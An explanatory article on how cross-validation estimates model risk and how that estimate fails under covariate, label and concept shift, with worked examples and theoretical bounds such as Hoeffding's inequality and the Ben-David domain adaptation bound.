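# Distribution shift and cross-validation: how machine learning validation fails when data are not independent and identically distributed

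## What cross-validation estimates and where it uses the i.i.d. assumption

Cross-validation (CV) estimates how well a statistical or machine learning model will predict cases not used to build it. An analyst with limited data splits it into parts, fits the model to all but one of them, scores it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. The average score is the estimate of performance on new cases. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) traces the motivation for the method to Larson, who noticed in 1931 that an algorithm looks better than it is when scored on its training data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

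Cross-validation assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no case carries information about another and every case comes from the same distribution. Real data often violate this assumption. For example, a hospital may apply a model built from last year's patients to next year's, or its records may include several visits by the same person. Dataset shift, or just shift, is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the training data and that in the data on which the model is used. How much shift or dependence undermines a validation score depends on how the argument for trusting that score uses the i.i.d. assumption.

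### Prediction, loss and risk

In supervised prediction, a learner receives labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling new ones. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of predicting from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. Colour and softness make up the input $x$, tastiness is the label $y$, and the papayas already tasted are the training data. The rule is a function $f$ that predicts a label for any $x$.

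A loss function $\ell(y, f(x))$ puts a number on how bad a prediction is. For classification it is commonly 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; for numerical predictions it is commonly the squared difference. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on a case from some distribution $Q$:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big].$$

With the 0/1 loss, the risk is the error rate. The subscript matters because a rule's risk depends on the distribution of cases. The same papaya rule might misclassify 5% of the fruit on one island and 20% on the next. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, therefore define risk under the deployment distribution, the distribution of cases the model is used on. Below, $Q$ is that distribution and $P$ is the training distribution, which produced the available data.

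We can't compute $R_Q(f)$ directly because we don't have all of $Q$. The obvious substitute is the average loss on the training data, but this can be far from $R_Q(f)$. As an extreme example of overfitting, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that memorises the label of each papaya in the sample and labels every other papaya "not tasty". Its training error is zero, but if half the island's papayas are tasty and no new one exactly matches an old one, its true error rate is one half.

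Practitioners therefore hold some data back from training. They fit the model on the training set, then use scores on the validation set for model selection, which means choosing among candidate models or settings. They use the test set only once, at the end, to estimate the risk of the chosen model. Baygin and colleagues would reserve the word "test" for data that played no role in development, because a score becomes a selection criterion as soon as someone uses it to choose.

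### The procedure

A single split leaves the estimate at the mercy of which cases happened to land in the held-out part, and it keeps those cases out of training. Cross-validation rotates the roles. In its usual form, with $k$ parts called folds:

1. Shuffle the $n$ cases and divide them into folds $T_1, \dots, T_k$ of roughly equal size.
2. For each fold $T_j$, fit the model to the other $k-1$ folds. Call the result $f_{-j}$.
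3. Compute the average loss of $f_{-j}$ on the cases in $T_j$.
4. Average the $k$ scores.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T_j}\ell\big(y, f_{-j}(x)\big).$$

The analyst then normally refits the model to all $n$ cases and deploys that version without scoring it. With ten folds and 1,000 cases, the scored models are trained on 900 cases each and the deployed model on all 1,000, so the estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic. Setting $k = n$ gives leave-one-out CV, where each fold is a single case. This nearly eliminates the pessimism but requires $n$ fits unless the model has a shortcut formula.

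The formula does not depend on the kind of model or loss. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* attributes the method's popularity to this generality, since splitting requires only that the data be identically distributed and that the training and validation samples be independent. Most other criteria for choosing models require much more, such as a particular loss or a known noise level. But CV has little else to rely on when its two conditions fail.

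### Where the proof uses each half of the assumption

Let $R(m)$ be the expected risk, on a new case from $Q$, of a model trained on $m$ cases, averaged over possible training sets from $P$. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) proves that leave-one-out CV is unbiased for $R(n-1)$ when each validation error is suitably weighted. Setting every weight to 1 and $P = Q$ in the proof gives the classical result for ordinary leave-one-out CV. Let $L_j = \ell(y_j, f_{-j}(x_j))$ be the loss on case $j$ of the model fitted without it.

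$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CV}_n] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[L_j]$$

*No assumption.* The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, whatever the data are like.

$$\mathbb{E}[L_j] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_P(f_{-j})\big]$$

The model $f_{-j}$ depends only on the other $n-1$ cases. Because case $j$ is independent of them, we can hold the model fixed and treat case $j$ as a fresh draw from $P$. This step would fail if case $j$ were a second scan of a patient whose first scan was in the training data. Given the training data, case $j$ would no longer be a typical draw from $P$, and the model would have an advantage on it that it will not have on new patients.

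$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_P(f_{-j})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(f_{-j})\big]$$

*Identical distribution, between training and deployment.* The step replaces $P$ with $Q$, and it needs the two to be the same.

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(f_{-j})\big] = R(n-1)$$

Because the training cases are identically distributed, any $n-1$ of them make the same kind of training set. Each $j$ therefore gives the same value, and the average over all $n$ is also that value.

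For $k$ equal folds the same steps lead to $R(n - n/k)$.

Suppose only the replacement of $P$ by $Q$ fails. The rest of the argument still holds, so CV gives a sound estimate of risk under $P$. The "identically distributed" half of the assumption determines which risk the estimate refers to. An analyst who looks only at the training data will not notice the failure, because it leaves no sign in those data.

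A simulation by Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, isolates the effect. They drew 100 training cases with 50 standard normal features and a label that was a linear function of the features plus noise, then drew test cases whose features had standard deviation $\lambda$ instead of 1. The relation of label to features never changed. CV predicted the test error well when the distributions matched, and much worse when they did not. They fitted the lasso, a penalised form of linear regression, but they also give an exact error formula for ordinary least squares, from which one can work out the size of the gap. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error averages

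$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \lambda^2\,\frac{50}{49}\right),$$

which is $2.02\sigma^2$ for $\lambda = 1$ and $5.08\sigma^2$ for $\lambda = 2$. Leave-one-out CV has an expectation of $2.04\sigma^2$ in both cases, since it involves only the training data. The step from 2.02 to 2.04 is the cost of training on 99 cases instead of 100. The step from 2.04 to 5.08 is shift.

Exchangeability, a weaker assumption than i.i.d., is enough for unbiasedness. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the $n$ cases and the future case are exchangeable together, then case $j$ and the other $n-1$ cases have the same joint distribution as the future case and $n-1$ training cases, so the expected loss is the same for both predictions.

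Exchangeability does not guarantee that the average loss converges to the right value as data accumulate. Suppose a laboratory calibrates its scanner once, imperfectly, and uses it for every case. The cases are exchangeable, but they share the calibration error, so adding more of them moves the average loss toward the error rate for this calibration rather than the average over calibrations. This is harmless if the model will be used only with this scanner. If it will be used with others, the future case is no longer exchangeable with the collected ones, and the estimate is no longer unbiased either.

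### How close a held-out score comes to the risk

Full independence gives a rate at which averages settle. Take one model $f$, fixed before anyone looks at the held-out data, and $m$ independent held-out cases from $P$, with losses between 0 and 1. Let $\hat R$ be the average loss on them. Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R - R_P(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

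To get 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m}}.$$

For $m = 1{,}000$ this is $\sqrt{3.689/2000} \approx 0.043$. A model that errs on 12% of 1,000 held-out cases therefore has a risk between about 7.7% and 16.3%. Halving the margin takes 4,000 cases. The inequality is loose because it holds for any model and any distribution. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 2 percentage points in the same example.

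Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the error in estimating $R_P(f)$, the risk under the distribution that supplied the held-out cases. With a million held-out cases the margin falls to 0.14 points, but if deployment differs from training, that margin does not apply to the risk in deployment.

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the model was fixed in advance. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia give the example of an analyst who tries several settings and keeps the one with the lowest validation error. Each setting's validation error is unbiased on its own, but the lowest is biased downwards because that setting was partly lucky, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. The standard fix is to require all the validation errors to be accurate at once, which multiplies the bound on the probability of failure by the number of settings. The margin of error then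 grows slowly with the number of settings, at least when they are listed beforehand. With 1,000 cases, it rises from 4.3 percentage points for one setting to 6.4 for 100 settings and 8.0 for 10,000.

### Errors that remain when the data are i.i.d.

Cross-validation has some weaknesses that are not caused by distribution shift but are easy to confuse with its effects. Statisticians have demonstrated the ones described below on simulated i.i.d. data. These weaknesses shrink with more data from the same source, but no amount of such data closes a gap between $R_P$ and $R_Q$.

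The person deploying a model cares about the error of that model, fitted to the data at hand. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that, for linear regression by ordinary least squares with Gaussian noise, the CV score is a more accurate estimate of the average error of models fitted to many data sets of the same size. The CV score depends on the data only through the inputs and the residuals, which are the differences between the observed labels and the full model's fitted values. The model's true error depends only on its coefficients. In this setting the residuals and coefficients are independent given the inputs, so the score contains no information about whether this particular model's error is higher or lower than is typical for those inputs. The CV score from a second data set with the same inputs and fresh noise would estimate the first model's error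 just as well as the first data set's own score.

How much the distinction between the fitted model's error and the average error across training sets matters depends on the ratio of cases to features. When both grow in proportion, the correlation between the CV score and the fitted model's error goes to zero. If the number of features stays fixed while the number of cases grows, the distinction stops mattering. The proof covers only least squares. In simulations with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no labels, Bates and colleagues found a correlation that was small but larger than for least squares. With regularised regression, the score weakly tracked the fitted model's error. CV therefore seems to lean towards estimating the average error, though its score can carry some information about the individual model.

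Error bars are the more practical trouble. The common recipe takes the standard deviation of the $n$ individual losses, divides by $\sqrt{n}$, and builds an interval as if the losses were independent. They are not, even when the cases are, because each case helps to train the models that other cases test. If $a_1$ is the variance of a single loss, $a_2$ the covariance of two losses in the same fold and $a_3$ the covariance of two losses in different folds, then with $b = n/k$ cases in each fold the variance of the CV score is

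$$\frac{a_1 + (b-1)\,a_2 + (n-b)\,a_3}{n},$$

and the recipe keeps only the first term. With 90 cases in ten folds the coefficients are 1/90, 8/90 and 81/90. A between-fold covariance just one hundredth the size of $a_1$ would then add 81% to the variance.

Bates and colleagues tested this method on a nearly identical design: 90 cases, 1,000 features of which four mattered, and a penalised logistic regression. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimator of the variance exists from a single run of CV, so estimating the covariances from the same run does not solve the problem.

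They propose a method they call nested cross-validation, which sets one fold aside, runs ordinary CV on the rest, and compares the resulting estimate with the average loss on the fold set aside. The squared difference, less the sampling noise of that fold, estimates how far CV typically is from the true error, and averaging over many random splits makes this estimate more stable. In their version of the 90-case problem, the miss rate fell from 28% to 13%, with intervals about one and a half times as wide. But on samples of 50 from a data set of crime rates in American communities, the new intervals still missed 14% of the time, against 24% for the old ones, and were nearly three times as wide. The procedure also needs roughly 1,000 times as many model fits as plain CV. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) addresses this problem for one family of models.

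Model selection can also overfit the CV error it tries to minimize. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 data sets of 64 cases each and, on each one, adjusted a classifier's settings over 100 steps to lower its four-fold CV error. On average, the CV error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose slowly as the tuning began to fit random quirks of the sample.

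They found the same pattern on 13 standard benchmark data sets when they compared a classifier with two adjustable settings to a more flexible version with a separate scale for every feature. The flexible version contains the simple one as a special case, so with the best settings it cannot do worse. On a heart disease data set with 170 training cases, the flexible version had a better leave-one-out score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%). It had a statistically significant advantage on only one of the 13 data sets.

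Reporting the score that guided the tuning biases the error estimate downward, and so, less obviously, does tuning once on all the data and then cross-validating with those settings fixed. Cawley and Talbot compared this second practice with retuning inside each fold, and it gave the lower error estimate on all 13 data sets. The difference was often small, but on a breast cancer data set it was 1.2 percentage points, more than five times the spread among the three classifiers they had compared fairly on the same data.

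The remedy is to treat tuning as part of fitting. An outer loop of folds estimates the error, and within each outer training set an inner loop of CV chooses the settings. This procedure is also called nested cross-validation, which is the older and more common use of the term. It aims to give a reliable score for a tuned model, whereas the method of Bates and colleagues aims to give a reliable confidence interval. By Baygin and colleagues' count, ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings take $10 \times (5 \times 20 + 1) = 1{,}010$ fits.

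Nested loops only protect against choices written into the program, and analysts make many of their choices outside it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes how analysts usually see a result, think of a new model because of it, and go back to the same held-out data. The new model then depends on those data, so it is not independent of the test cases, even though the cases are independent of one another. A margin calculated for a list of candidates fixed beforehand therefore no longer strictly applies.

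The harm from reusing a held-out set may be modest when the set is large. In competitions on the Kaggle platform, entrants repeatedly check their progress against one held-out set, and a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined over 100 of these competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting to the first set. Cawley and Talbot worked with much smaller samples, mostly a few hundred training cases, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Both of a competition's held-out sets usually come from the same pool of data, so the Kaggle result is reassuring about reuse but does not show how models perform under distribution shift.

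## Three kinds of shift and what each does to the error rate

How far a model's risk in deployment, $R_Q$, lies from the $R_P$ that cross-validation estimates depends on which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed. That distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

The product $P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$ combines how often each input occurs with how likely each label is for that input. The product $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$ combines how common each class is with what the inputs look like within it. Each of the three standard kinds of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone:

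| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ |
| Prior probability shift (label shift) | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | $P(x)$ |

Covariate shift occurs if, for example, a wet season brings more soft papayas, but a papaya of a given colour and softness is still as likely to taste good. Concept shift occurs if the mix of fruit stays the same but the tasters become fussier.

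### Causes, effects and names

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tie the definitions to whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs, a distinction they credit to Fawcett and Flach. Inputs cause the label in their example of credit card fraud, where a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. The label causes the inputs when, for example, a disease produces symptoms. The paper uses the term "covariate shift" only where inputs cause labels, and "prior probability shift" only where labels cause inputs.

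A cause can become rarer or more common while the mechanism that links it to its effects stays the same. In an example from *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025), prevention makes an infection rarer, but the clinical picture of those who have it does not change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in the mechanism while the cause stays as common as before. In disease problems, the label causes the inputs, so concept shift is a change in $P(x\mid y)$. The last row of the table therefore applies only where inputs cause labels.

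The direction matters because a change in class frequencies also changes $P(y\mid x)$. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. When 10% of people are sick, someone with the symptom is sick with probability $0.08/(0.08+0.09) = 47\%$. When 40% are sick, the probability is $0.32/(0.32+0.06) = 84\%$. An analyst who looked only at $P(y\mid x)$ would conclude that the relation of disease to symptom had changed, although the symptom is still as common among the sick and among the healthy as before. When each input permits only one label, however, covariate shift and label shift can hold at the same time, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out.

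Authors use the names inconsistently. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) lists "population drift" as a current synonym for covariate shift and "target shift" as one for prior probability shift. These synonyms are harmless, but some definitions conflict. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in $P(y\mid x)$, which most authors hold fixed. Their own paper, written to settle the terminology, is also inconsistent: its formal definition of prior probability shift keeps $P(x\mid y)$ fixed, but its conclusion keeps $P(y\mid x)$ fixed. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) also defines label shift with $P(y\mid x)$ fixed. But since $P(y) = \sum_x P(y\mid x)P(x)$, the class frequencies can then change only if $P(x)$ changes, so label shift under this definition is covariate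 shift.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the usual formula for label shift but uses the appearance of a new class as its example. This example fits the formula badly because the training data contain no inputs from the new class, so there is no $P(x\mid y)$ to keep the same. Checking which factor a paper holds fixed is safer than relying on the name it uses for the shift.

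### Covariate shift: a different mix of easy and hard cases

Suppose a model errs on 2% of cases in region A and 20% of cases in region B, and 90% of the training data come from A. Its risk under the training distribution is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%,$$

and cross-validation will report something close to that. If deployment cases split evenly between the regions, the risk is

$$0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 11\%.$$

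The model is exactly as good in each region as it was in validation, yet the error rate has almost tripled.

In general, write $r(x)$ for the model's expected loss at input $x$. Under covariate shift $r(x)$ is the same in training and deployment, so

$$R_Q - R_P = \sum_x \big[Q(x) - P(x)\big]\, r(x).$$

In the example, 40% of the cases move from A to B, where the error rate is 18 points higher, so the overall error rate rises by $0.4 \times 18 = 7.2$ points. Covariate shift changes the risk only if the model's error rate differs between the inputs that become more common and those that become rarer. A model with a 5% error rate in both regions would still have a 5% error rate after the shift. Its error rate would be higher than the present model's in validation but lower in deployment. If deployment cases all came from A, the present model's error rate would fall to 2% and the validation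 score would be too pessimistic.

A single average hides the difference between the regions. If an analyst reports 2% for A and 20% for B, readers can calculate the error rate for any mix of the two, provided nothing else differs.

### Prior probability shift: a different mix of classes

Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 5% of negatives and 30% of positives. When 10% of cases are positive, its overall error rate is $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 7.5\%$. If prevalence rises to 40% and the inputs within each class look the same as before, the two class-specific error rates stay the same, but the overall rate rises to $0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 15\%$. Each extra percentage point of prevalence adds 0.25 percentage points to the overall error rate.

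Other measures of quality do not always change in the same direction as the error rate. At 10% prevalence, 7% of all cases are true positives and 4.5% are false positives, so a positive prediction is right 61% of the time. At 40% prevalence it is right 90% of the time, so a clinic that acts only on positive results might think the model had improved. But negative predictions are right only 83% of the time, down from 97% at 10% prevalence.

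The error rate can also stay the same while the model stops being the best one to use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a problem with a single input, normally distributed around 1.5 in one class and around −1.5 in the other. If the variance in each class is 0.5 and the classes are equally common in training, the best rule puts the boundary at zero and misclassifies 1.7% of cases in each class. If the class centred on 1.5 later makes up 80% of cases, the rule's overall error rate is still 1.7%, since the rate is the same in both classes. But the best boundary is now about −0.23, which would reduce the error rate to 1.3%. The validation score is still correct, but keeping the old boundary causes avoidable errors.

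### Concept shift: the same inputs with different labels

Return to the two regions in their original proportions, and flip the labels of one in ten cases in A at random. The model was right on 98% of cases in A and is now wrong on a tenth of those. It was wrong on 2% and is now right on a tenth of those. Its error rate in A becomes

$$0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 11.6\%,$$

and the overall error rises from 3.8% to $0.9 \times 11.6\% + 0.1 \times 20\% \approx 12.4\%$. That is a bigger rise than the move to an even split caused, and the inputs have not changed at all. Nobody could find it by comparing old inputs with new ones.

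*Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example of this, in which all cats become "dogs" and all dogs become "cats" while the pictures stay the same. An error rate of 3.8% would become 96.2%, and unlabelled pictures would not reveal the change. Real cases are milder, such as the chapter's examples of diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which change over time, and names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

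Concept shift often comes from a variable that nobody recorded. Suppose a disease affects 10% of non-smokers and 30% of smokers everywhere. The overall rate is 14% in a population where 20% smoke and 20% in one where half smoke. If the data include smoking, the difference between the populations is covariate shift. If the data omit it, people with identical records have different risks in the two populations, and the same difference is concept shift. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on the choice of inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that concept shift is prevalent in tabular data because variables are often missing. In computer vision, where people label images consistently, shifts in the inputs are the prevalent kind.

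### When several things change at once

Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought the cause and the mechanism rarely change together, and considered such shifts impossible to solve. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead start from the view that real shifts combine both changes. In one of their examples, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They ask how much of such a drop to attribute to differences in the people and how much to a different relation between people's characteristics and employment.

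How much of the rise in error is due to each shift depends on which one we apply first. Suppose the cases split evenly between the two regions and one label in ten flips in A. The error is then $0.5 \times 11.6\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 15.8\%$, a rise of 12.0 points. If we change the mix first, it accounts for 7.2 points and the flipped labels for the other 4.8. If we flip the labels first, they account for 8.6 points, because more of the cases are still in A.

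Cai and colleagues avoid choosing an order. They compare the old and new relation on a shared distribution of inputs, with weights proportional to

$$\frac{P(x)\,Q(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)},$$

which is large only where an input is common in both places. The change in error then has three parts: moving from the training inputs to the shared ones, changing the relation on the shared ones, and moving from there to the deployment inputs. In the example the shared distribution puts 79% of its weight on A, and the parts come to 1.9, 7.6 and 2.5 points.

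| Method | Points from covariate shift | Points from concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix, then the labels | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Change the labels, then the mix | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Shared distribution (Cai and colleagues) | 4.4 | 7.6 |

None of these divisions is uniquely correct, and Cai and colleagues say that the allocation between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. The split is still useful because each kind of shift has a different remedy. If the relation has changed, the analyst may need new labels from Maryland or additional input variables. If Maryland simply has more people of kinds that were hard to predict in West Virginia, refitting with more weight on those people may be enough. If Maryland has kinds of people whom West Virginia's data barely cover, someone has to survey them.

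A tempting shortcut is to train a model on each data set, test it on the other, and blame any extra error on a changed relation. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, moved the inputs of two synthetic data sets apart while keeping the relation identical, and a score of this kind rose from 0.001 to 0.346. The models were extrapolating, and their errors looked like concept shift. Oda instead pools the data sets and measures how much a case reveals about which set it came from:

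$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y\mid X).$$

Here $Z$ is the set an example came from, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The term $I(Z;X)$ is the reduction in uncertainty about $Z$ from knowing the input, and $I(Z;Y\mid X)$ is the further reduction from also knowing the label. This second term is zero under pure covariate shift. It is also zero where the two sets have no inputs in common, even if their labelling mechanisms differ completely, because no input has labels from both sets to compare.

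Tasche studies a narrower combination, in which $Q(x,y) = h(x)\,g(y)\,P(x,y)$ for some functions $h$ and $g$. Any label shift combined with a covariate shift, in either order, has this form. Deployment inputs alone no longer determine the shift, so the analyst needs further assumptions or some labels.

### How much the risk can change: the total variation bound

Without any assumption about the kind of shift, the size of the shift limits the change in risk. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

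$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_{x,y} |Q(x,y) - P(x,y)|.$$

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $M$. Let $G$ be the set of cases that are more probable under $Q$ than under $P$, and $L$ the set of those that are less probable. Then

$$R_Q - R_P = \sum_{G} (Q-P)\,\ell \;-\; \sum_{L} (P-Q)\,\ell.$$

Both distributions sum to 1, so the probability gained on $G$ equals the probability lost on $L$, and each equals $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. The sum over $G$ is therefore at most $M \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, and the sum over $L$ is at least zero. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives the same limit in the other direction, so

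$$|R_Q - R_P| \le M \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

In the first example, the share of region A falls from 90% to 50%. The relationship between input and label doesn't change, so the total variation distance is 0.4, and with the 0/1 loss the bound on the change in error rate is 40 percentage points. The actual change was 7.2 points. The bound is much larger because it covers the worst case, a model that is always right in A and always wrong in B, while this model's error rates in the two regions differ by 18 points.

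The diagnostic model's error rate changed by 7.5 points, against a bound of 30. The bound is much closer to the actual change for the flipped labels. If each input originally had one correct label, flipping a tenth of the labels in 90% of the cases gives a distance of 0.09, which makes the bound 9 points, and the error rose by 8.6. The rise was close to the bound because the model was nearly always right before the flips, so almost every flipped label turned a correct answer into an error.

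Squared error has no maximum, so the bound does not apply to the simulation by Xu and Tibshirani, where a wider spread of inputs more than doubled the error. Also, no method can accurately estimate the distance in the bound from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, get round that difficulty by considering only the differences between $P$ and $Q$ that matter to a given class of models $\mathcal{H}$. Their theorem covers classification into two classes. It requires $\mathcal{H}$ to have a finite VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Given $m$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

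$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; R_P(f) \;+\; \tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} \;+\; 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}} \;+\; \lambda.$$

- $R_P(f)$ is the risk that cross-validation estimates.
- $\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares the inputs. Take two models from $\mathcal{H}$ and find how often they disagree on the training inputs and how often on the deployment inputs. The term is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of models.
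- The square root is an allowance for having only $m$ inputs from each distribution with which to measure that gap.
- $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $R_P(h) + R_Q(h)$ that any single model $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach. It is small if some model would do well in both places.

Let $h^*$ be the model that attains $\lambda$. In deployment, $f$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement in deployment is at most their rate in training plus the gap between the two distributions. In training, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of $f$ in deployment is therefore at most $R_P(f)$ plus the gap plus $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the sum of $h^*$'s errors in training and deployment.

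Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the middle terms, because checking whether two models disagree does not require labels. Nobody can measure $\lambda$ without deployment labels, because it includes the error of $h^*$ in deployment. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough labels to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere.

Concept shift enters the bound through $\lambda$. Flipping the labels leaves the inputs unchanged, so the true gap is zero. But no model can predict random flips, so $\lambda$ is at least 9 points, and it is at most 16.2, the sum of our model's two error rates. If all labels flipped, every model's two error rates would add up to 100% and the bound would allow any error rate. An analyst who concludes from a small measured gap that the model is safe has assumed that $\lambda$ is small without testing it.

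The bound is also numerically loose. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, training a classifier on reviews of one type of product to judge whether reviews of another were positive. They took $\lambda$ to be negligible, which is reasonable because people praise books and clothes in much the same words. Their linear classifier had a VC dimension of 1,601, and they had at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each type. With 5,000 reviews and 95% confidence, the square root term alone is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews. They say they have too little data for meaningful numerical bounds, and use the theory for its qualitative predictions. The results supported the prediction that the more easily a classifier could tell two product types apart, the worse a model trained on one would do on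 the other.

Other versions of the bound replace $\lambda$ with a direct measure of concept shift. One version, in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), adds the total variation distance to the average difference between the training and deployment labelling functions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, object that such an average can be meaningless. If deployment includes a region C that the training distribution does not cover, the training labelling function is undefined in C, so the difference there is arbitrary.

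Chen and Xia instead use optimal transport, which matches two distributions at the least total distance, to pair each training input with deployment inputs close to it. They then compare the label distributions within each pair. The change in risk is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the total distance of the matching times a constant for how sharply the loss can vary with the input. The second is the average label difference times a constant for how sharply the loss can vary with the label. This works for regression and for noisy labels, and both terms can be estimated, but estimating the second still requires labels from deployment as well as training.

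### When covariate shift does no harm

Covariate shift can make the validation score wrong, and it can make the fitted model worse than another model that could have been fitted to the same data. The second problem largely disappears when the model is correctly specified, meaning that its family includes the true relation of label to input. That relation is the same everywhere, so with enough data the fit approaches it wherever the training inputs lie, provided they vary enough to determine it.

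Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a strong version of this for a broad set of parametric models. Ordinary maximum likelihood, fitted to the training data with no correction for the shift, comes within a constant factor of the best that any algorithm can achieve in the worst case. Its excess loss in deployment, compared with the true relation, shrinks in proportion to

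$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_Q\,\mathcal{I}_P^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $\mathcal{I}_P$ and $\mathcal{I}_Q$ are the Fisher information matrices, which express how much a case from each distribution reveals about the model's parameters. The ratio is large when deployment predictions depend on parameters about which the training inputs reveal little.

Even a correct model can predict worse after a shift if it was trained on few data. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) makes this point about credit scoring, where a model that was well specified at development may still predict worse once applicants come from a part of the population that the development data covered thinly. The linear model in Xu and Tibshirani's simulation was also correct, but its error rose because it had only 100 training cases. With 10,000 cases, by the same least-squares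 formula, doubling the spread of the inputs would raise the expected error only from $1.005\sigma^2$ to $1.020\sigma^2$.

Even when a model is correct, its validation score can be wrong. Suppose label noise makes the lowest achievable error 2% in region A and 20% in region B. A correct model achieves these rates, so refitting would not improve it, but cross-validation still gives an error rate of 3.8% when users will see 11%. The two rates match only if the error rate is the same across inputs or the differences happen to cancel.

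When the family does not include the true relation, the best model in it depends on where the inputs lie. For example, if the label is exactly $x^2$ and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line is $x - \tfrac16$, with a mean squared error of $1/180$. On inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, the same line has a mean squared error of $241/180$, while the best line for that range, $3x - \tfrac{13}{6}$, has an error of $1/180$. More data from the original range would only bring the fitted line closer to $x - \tfrac16$, which is the wrong line for the new range.

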